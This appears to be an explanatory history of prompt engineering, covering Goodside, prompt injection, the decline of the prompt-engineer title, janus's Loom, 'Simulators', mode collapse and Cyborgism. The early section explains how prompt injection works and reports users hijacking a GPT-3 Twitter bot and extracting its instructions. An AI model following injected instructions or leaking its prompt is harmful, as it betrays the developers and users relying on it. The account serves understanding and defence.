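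Willison (2022) named the flaw the next day, 12 September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Prompt injection means text inside a program's input that the model follows as if it were the programmer's instruction. For example, a translation service built on GPT-3 joins the developer's instruction and the customer's text into one string, and nothing in that string reliably separates the instruction from the text to be translated. Instruction tuning probably made the problem worse, since it trains a model to carry out requests.

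Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but one OpenAI model already accepted instructions and input separately and was still vulnerable. In April 2023 he added that separating them looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Using a second prompt to detect attacks has the same weakness, because that prompt also has to include the attacker's text.

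Within days, Twitter users had tried it on a real product, a bot run by the recruitment site remoteli.io that used GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. On 15 September, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, users got the bot to repeat or generate any phrase they liked. They also got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work. One reply promised to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. Developers still have no complete fix in 2026, and the risk is greater now that models can act on people's accounts.

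Goodside was the first to make the flaw widely known, but probably not the first to find it. The company Preamble says that it found the flaw in text-davinci-002 and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble published this account on 22 September, with an image of the first email, as *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The account is Preamble's own, and confirmation of receipt doesn't show what OpenAI thought of the report. Still, on this evidence Preamble deserves credit for the earlier private report, Goodside for the public demonstration and Willison for the name.

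### From hobby to job

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers, hired Goodside as a staff prompt engineer in December 2022. The Cognitive Revolution calls him the world's first. That may be true of the full title, including the seniority grade "staff", but others had a claim to being the first prompt engineer. In *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*, Andrew Mayne describes a similar route into the industry that also began with a tweet.

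Much of the work at Scale was red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before other people do. AI companies paid Scale to bombard their models with intricate prompts and find out how someone might get them to produce spam or other unwanted material. Goodside traced his interest in this to AI Dungeon, where players had discovered that they could raise their score by asking for 20,000 points. He later worked on evaluations too, and in September 2024, still at Scale, he was promoting a contest with cash prizes for questions that would be hard for AI.

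In early 2023 Goodside described prompting much as Reynolds and McDonell had, telling The Washington Post that the skill lay in giving the model a story that "can only be completed in one way". To get step-by-step reasoning, he advised putting the phrase at the start of the model's answer, so that it read as the model's idea. He attached little importance to the word "engineer", comparing it to calling someone at Subway a "sandwich artist". People tried many prompts and kept whichever worked best.

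In 2024 Goodside said that prompting was becoming "more programming than poetry", and his own account of it was more systematic. He advised developers to begin with a plain instruction, add solved examples until no more fit in the prompt, and then have a program pick the most relevant examples for each new input. Fine-tuning came last, because it costs more and can reuse good answers from the earlier steps. At every stage, developers should look for a part of the task to split off, perhaps for a smaller model or ordinary software. He also thought that people neglected edge cases, where the right output is unclear and the model needs an example to settle it.

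### Did better models make the job obsolete?

For a few months in 2023, prompt engineering looked like a new profession. Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year, a figure the Los Angeles Times put in the headline of *$335,000 pay offered for ‘AI whisperer’ jobs in red-hot market* (2023). Some doubted it would last. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted in Axios' *AI's rise generates new job title* (2023), suspected that prompt engineer was "not the job of the future". Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared prompt engineers to the search specialists who sold secret techniques in Google's early days.

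The doubters were largely right about the job title. Fortune (2025) called the role obsolete and reported that searches for it on the job site Indeed had peaked in April 2023. Searches measure job seekers' interest rather than hiring, but Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, also said that prompt engineering was a useful skill and "not an entire title". TechRepublic's *Forget Prompt Engineering* reported that companies were hiring other AI specialists and training all their staff to use the tools. Goodside had conceded in 2024 that few companies outside technology needed a full-time prompt engineer, and that most of the demand came from the AI industry itself, especially from people preparing training data.

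Goodside called the release of ChatGPT probably the biggest event in the history of prompt engineering, because it made prompting much easier. Users no longer had to know about tokens or trailing spaces. Individual tricks also didn't last, because developers could use a trick that produced better answers to generate training data, and the next model would give the better answers without it. By September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 worked through problems without being told to, and Goodside said that telling it to think step by step often made it worse. Goodside called prompting o1 "alien to me" in a post that Willison saved.

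Goodside compared prompt engineering to a forest fire that keeps moving outwards while each tree burns only briefly. On this view, the skill has moved to deciding what information a model needs. In a January 2023 post quoted by Willison (2023), he had already divided prompt engineering into "context engineering", selecting and preparing that information, and "prompt programming", writing clear instructions. "Context engineering" caught on two years later. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy both preferred it to "prompt engineering", and Willison (2025) thought it might last. Karpathy argued that people associate prompts with short everyday requests, whereas a serious application has to fill the context window with the right information for each step.

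How much of the old skill survives depends on how broadly one defines prompt engineering. The field has grown if it includes automatic document retrieval, though Goodside admitted that one has to "squint a bit" to count that. Most of the skill has gone if the term means knowing which odd phrase to type. The people who say that the skill moved tend to be those who practise it, and Goodside acknowledged that his own view of its importance might be "somewhat self-serving".

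The case for evaluation is stronger because it doesn't depend on renaming old work. Meincke and colleagues found that results still depend on wording, so somebody has to test prompts. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) goes further and argues that prompting is a behavioural science of language models. Job advertisements also combine the two kinds of work. In *Prompt Engineer*, an undated listing for new graduates at $120,000 to $145,000, Scale AI seeks red-team hackers and people who can devise new evaluations. In *Research Engineer, Prompt Research, MTV*, also undated, Google seeks a "Prompt Scientist" whose duties include fine-tuning and building tools.

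## From Loom to "Simulators" and cyborgism (2021–2026)

Goodside wanted prompts that GPT-3 could complete in only one way. Other users were more interested in the many ways it could continue the same text, and built tools to explore them. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described a writing tool that kept several completions of each passage and let the writer continue from any of them, producing a tree of branching versions of the story.

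They compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in its own branch of the universe. Each run of a language model similarly follows one of many possible futures. A prompt can also leave facts about the present undecided. If it introduces a mysterious mentor, he will turn out to be good in some completions and evil in others.

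### Loom

The best-known tool of this kind is Loom, built by the writer janus. Janus's website has a guide adapted from the 2021 prompting paper, which janus calls "my paper".

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay by NicholasKees and janus, ends with a personal account in which janus traces Loom back to AI Dungeon. GPT-3's first attempt at a passage was usually much worse than what it could write with some luck, but each retry took about 15 seconds and the game did not keep the alternatives. janus saved them in linked Google Docs, then wrote a web app that ran many games at once and displayed up to a dozen completions together. In one story from this period, a character mentioned a "Loom of Time", and a later branch included an operating manual for it. janus built the real Loom after getting access to OpenAI's API.

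Loom generates several completions, the user picks one, and Loom generates several more from that point. The rejected branches stay in the tree, so the user can go back to them. janus usually branched again within a paragraph, choosing from a handful of completions or sometimes from more than 100, and often wrote almost nothing by hand. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

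A user who picks one of five options at each of ten steps reads 50 passages and selects one of 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible paths. Each choice conveys at most log2(5), or 2.32, bits of information, so ten choices give the user at most about 23 bits of control over the text. Typing two tokens picked freely from GPT-3's list of 50,000 would convey more.

Even so, 23 bits can change a story completely. If only one completion in five moves the story towards what the user wants, GPT-3 without selection would make ten such moves in a row about once in ten million attempts, whereas a Loom user only has to find one suitable passage at each step.

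### "Variant Extrusion"

In janus's story "Variant Extrusion", written with GPT-3 in the style of the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Professor Quirrell tells Harry about magical books that hold many possible stories at once, with spirits that are aware of themselves only on the page. A slide then begins to type itself, and Harry guesses that the text is creating a universe as he reads it. The characters seem to notice that they are inside a text generator.

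The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the story in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* and called it a "rigged demo". janus had picked a favourite result after working with Loom for a long time, and Alexander then quoted the best parts. Nobody has published the number of choices behind the story, but a hundred choices among five options would add up to 232 bits of information. The story is good evidence that GPT-3 could write such passages, since each had to turn up among a limited number of completions, but it gives almost no indication of how often GPT-3's characters would reach this idea without a person selecting for it.

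The theme also has an ordinary explanation. janus told Alexander that it usually starts with a mistake, such as a Victorian character taking out a mobile phone. GPT-3 then has to continue a text in which that happened, and a dream or a simulation is a plausible reason for it. GPT-3's training data also included discussions of GPT-2, many of them with examples of GPT-2 repeating itself. In one of janus's attempts to generate documentation for Loom, GPT-3 got stuck repeating the word "and", then wrote that the essay was about how to use GPT-2.

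### Does the multiverse picture explain anything?

Reynolds and McDonell had tested their tool on five people, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before, though the group was small and probably enthusiastic. Users also became passive when generating text was easier than editing it, and left nearly all the writing to GPT-3.

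The multiverse picture did lead Reynolds and McDonell to one useful feature, a rule for when to branch. GPT-3 sometimes gives a single token a probability above 99 per cent, and forcing a branch there produces nonsense. They therefore proposed branching where the probability is spread out, by taking different tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold.

But a commenter on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk, pointed out that the picture fits a chess engine equally well. An engine scores the possible moves, those scores can be turned into probabilities, and the possible games form a branching tree. The commenter suspected that the idea seems deeper for language models because people read so much into text.

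This is a good objection to treating branching as a discovery. The better part of the comparison is uncertainty about the present, because a chess position has no equivalent of the mentor who may turn out to be evil. Poker has hidden cards, but they come from a fixed deck, while a paragraph of fiction leaves an unlimited number of things unsaid.

### "Simulators"

In September 2022 janus, then working at the AI company Conjecture, published the essay "Simulators" on LessWrong. It addressed people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. Before GPT-3, they had mostly discussed three kinds of advanced AI: agents, which pursue goals; oracles, which answer questions truthfully; and genies, which carry out commands. janus argued that a base model like GPT-3 is none of these.

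The argument starts from how a base model is trained. For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. If "yes" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, the average penalty is lowest when the model predicts exactly those proportions. Training therefore favours matching the text, whether or not the text is true, helpful or directed at a goal.

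GPT can write an agent's words, but it can just as easily write the words of the agent's enemy, or end the scene and drop both. During training it predicts only existing text, and its predictions never affect what it has to predict next. janus therefore saw no reason to expect it to make future text more predictable or to resist being switched off. People often answer questions wrongly, and a good prediction has to include their mistakes, so GPT is not an oracle. Following commands, as a genie does, is only one of many patterns in its training data.

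janus called the model a simulator and the characters or processes in its text simulacra. The comparison is with physics. If a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, although those laws govern everything the student does. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT may reflect only the character that the prompt called up. This restates Gwern's maxim about sampling, and it has the same weakness, since a defender can blame any failure on the character.

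Gwern had instead written that people who use GPT long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus objected that this view assumes an actor behind the roles without evidence for one.

### What the critics said

The sharpest criticism in the comments was that the vocabulary doesn't explain why a model says a particular thing. A follower of janus can say that GPT-4 gave some answer because it was simulating someone who would give that answer, but this doesn't explain why it gave that answer rather than another. Another user replied that the essay was meant to correct basic misunderstandings about what these models are trained to do, but conceded that "simulator" is too vague to add much for someone who already understands the training.

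I think the critic is right about mechanisms, but the vocabulary does lead to some predictions. One commenter put them as a rule: work out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then predict what that process would write next. The rule fails when the process can do something the model can't, such as factor a very large number, but it is a reasonable first guess for a base model. The rule also separates GPT from a game-playing system such as AlphaZero. Another commenter noted that AlphaZero can't continue a Magnus Carlsen game in his style from the first 20 moves, because it was trained to win.

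A separate dispute was about what happens inside the model. Some readers had taken janus to mean that GPT works by simulating the writer's mind. A critic thought this unlikely and gave the example of a page that prints a hash, a scrambled code computed from some text, before the text itself. The writer had the text first and computed the code from it, but GPT has to predict them in the opposite order, so replaying the writer's steps wouldn't help. Defenders answered that the essay describes how a text develops as the model adds tokens, not how the model chooses each one. That reading makes the essay easier to defend but less surprising. janus later said that the essay mostly stated obvious things, and that they would feel they had "failed abysmally" if it remained their most important contribution.

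### The favourite random number

By the time "Simulators" appeared, many GPT-3 users had moved to instruction-tuned models, which fit its description less well. Alexander gave a simple example. When he asked an older GPT-3 model for a random number, the answers varied, and some weren't numbers at all. The tuned model nearly always chose 63, to which it gave a probability of about 36 per cent. (At temperature 1 it should have chosen 63 only about that often, so Alexander probably used a lower temperature or ran too few samples to tell.)

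janus investigated this in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022. Mode collapse here means that a model strongly favours a few completions when many others would be reasonable. With a different prompt, the tuned model text-davinci-002 preferred 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Telling the tuned model that the number came from a fair die didn't remove the bias. It gave a much flatter spread when the prompt imitated a session of the programming language Python.

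The effect extended beyond numbers. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept responding that there was no single answer and that it was up to the individual. janus rewrote part of the response to say that some people naively mistake shadows for substance. The model's continuation fit the new text but ended with the same closing sentence, word for word.

Raising the temperature didn't help much. A token that is 99 times as likely as another at T = 1 is still about 27 times as likely at T = 1.4, because the ratio becomes 99^(1/1.4). At T = 1.9 the ratio falls to about 11, but the thousands of nonsensical tokens also gain probability, and janus got word salad. The lack of variety was a serious problem for Loom, because choosing between five completions gives the user no control if they all have the same content.

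janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce text that scores well with a system trained on people's ratings. This turned out to be wrong for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained it on human-written examples and on model outputs with top ratings, without reinforcement learning. janus added a correction and apologised, after months of discussing the supposed cause with dozens of people.

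A later post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and base and tuned models did not differ consistently on other prompts. But a commenter found text-davinci-003 far more limited than its predecessor at poetry, and argued that measuring one token at a time can miss this. OpenAI had once trained a model too hard to produce positive text, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties. Such a model may give many possible next words a reasonable probability and still reach the same ending.

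The evidence therefore supports janus's observation better than the first explanation. Tuning can narrow a model's output, but how much depends on the method, the prompt and what is measured. Newer models still produce some numbers more often than others. In *Picking a Random Number*, Mihalik found that every major AI company in the test had at least one model that always chose 4 when asked for a number from 1 to 6. But Mihalik did not compare these models with their base versions, so the pattern may come from the original training text.

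### "Cyborgism"

In February 2023, NicholasKees and janus turned this preference for base models into a research proposal. *Cyborgism* argued that OpenAI's plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants was dangerous, because a good assistant needs stable goals, long-term coherence and a clear understanding of its situation, and a dangerous autonomous agent would need the same things. It proposed leaving the base model as it was and having a person supply the goals. Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the name "cyborgism".

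On this view, some of the base model's faults become useful. Developers of a public chatbot want consistent output because it has to avoid bad answers, but a researcher looking for ideas can throw bad answers away and cares mainly about the best ones. If one completion in 50 contains a good idea, 100 completions have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one, though somebody has to read them all and recognise it. The essay proposed building more tools like Loom and training alignment researchers to use them.

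janus's account was the main evidence that this could work, and it was frank about the results. janus had used GPT-3 to explore new concepts, draft posts and argue with simulated researchers, but said that it had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research because it was too weak. The benefits were mostly indirect. Long hours with GPT-3 had taught janus how such models behave, and janus reported having written about chain-of-thought prompting in 2020, two years before it was widely known.

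#### Who is steering?

The proposal depends on the human being "the only one steering". One commenter objected that the model also affects the direction whenever it writes a passage, and another asked how anyone could tell whether a person was still in control. NicholasKees agreed that the question was critical and said working out how to keep the human in control was the point of the project.

The earlier arithmetic supports the doubters. Ten choices among five passages give the user at most 23 bits of control, while the model writes every word of all 50 passages. janus described a similar experience. janus could control any feature of a story, but only so many at once, and had not planned for the "Loom of Time" to come with a manual. Loom users have real control because they can reject any direction, but they may not notice the directions the model never offers.

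The practice also carries a psychological risk. One user described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and being hurt by what the characters said. janus had felt the same loss of boundary, but found that seeing several completions together made each one seem more arbitrary and so less upsetting.

#### Would it speed up the wrong research?

Tools that help alignment researchers could equally help people building more powerful AI. *Cyborgism* called this the weakest part of the plan. It suggested avoiding public demonstrations, keeping some tools private and abandoning the project if the risk grew too great, but admitted that more effective tools would be harder to contain. It also argued that some tools might help alignment research more than work on more powerful AI, because alignment research involves more philosophy and less trial and error. That is plausible,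 but the essay named no tool that clearly would.

Another objection was that the plan would not speed up research enough. If a model instantly does a share p of the work, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast, which is twice as fast when p is one-half and ten times as fast when p is nine-tenths. A critic concluded that autonomous agents would overtake teams that have to wait for a person. A defender agreed that this would happen eventually, but thought it worth finding out how far people could get first.

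### From base models to LLM whisperers

*Cyborgism* invited readers to a Discord server, and two training programmes for alignment researchers took up the idea in 2023. Conjecture had its own version of Loom, called Bonsai, and another version, Worldspider, ran inside a code editor. But base models became harder to get. In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew public access to code-davinci-002, one of janus's preferred models, and it offered the GPT-4 base model only to selected researchers. Loom users could instead run models on their own computers. The public code page, socketteer's *loom*, now explains how to use it with Meta's Llama 3.

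Around this time, newspapers were using "AI whisperer" for professional prompt writers such as Goodside. On LessWrong, people came to use "LLM whisperer" (for "large language model") for janus and others who study models through long, open-ended conversations. Their subject changed as chatbots replaced base models. janus now works mainly on the personalities and welfare of chat models, and considers welfare very important for alignment but dislikes the term "model welfare". In 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew heavily on janus's views when writing about the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

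Interest in base models has continued. janus found a way to make Claude Opus 4, a chat model, drop its assistant persona and write more like a base model. A commenter asked whether this recovered the base model or only got the assistant to imitate one. An imitation could match a base model's style without its range of rare completions, which provide much of its value. Comparing many of these outputs with samples from Opus 4's base model would help settle the question, but Anthropic does not offer that model to the public.

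Critics have also asked what the whisperers can do that other users can't. In a 2026 discussion, one critic asked to see whisperers who, as programmers or artists, get better results from these models than anyone else. In 2023, janus had based the case for whisperers more on their noticing strange behaviour early. Mode collapse is a good example of both the value and the limits of this, since janus noticed it through months of close contact with text-davinci-002 but attributed it to the wrong cause.
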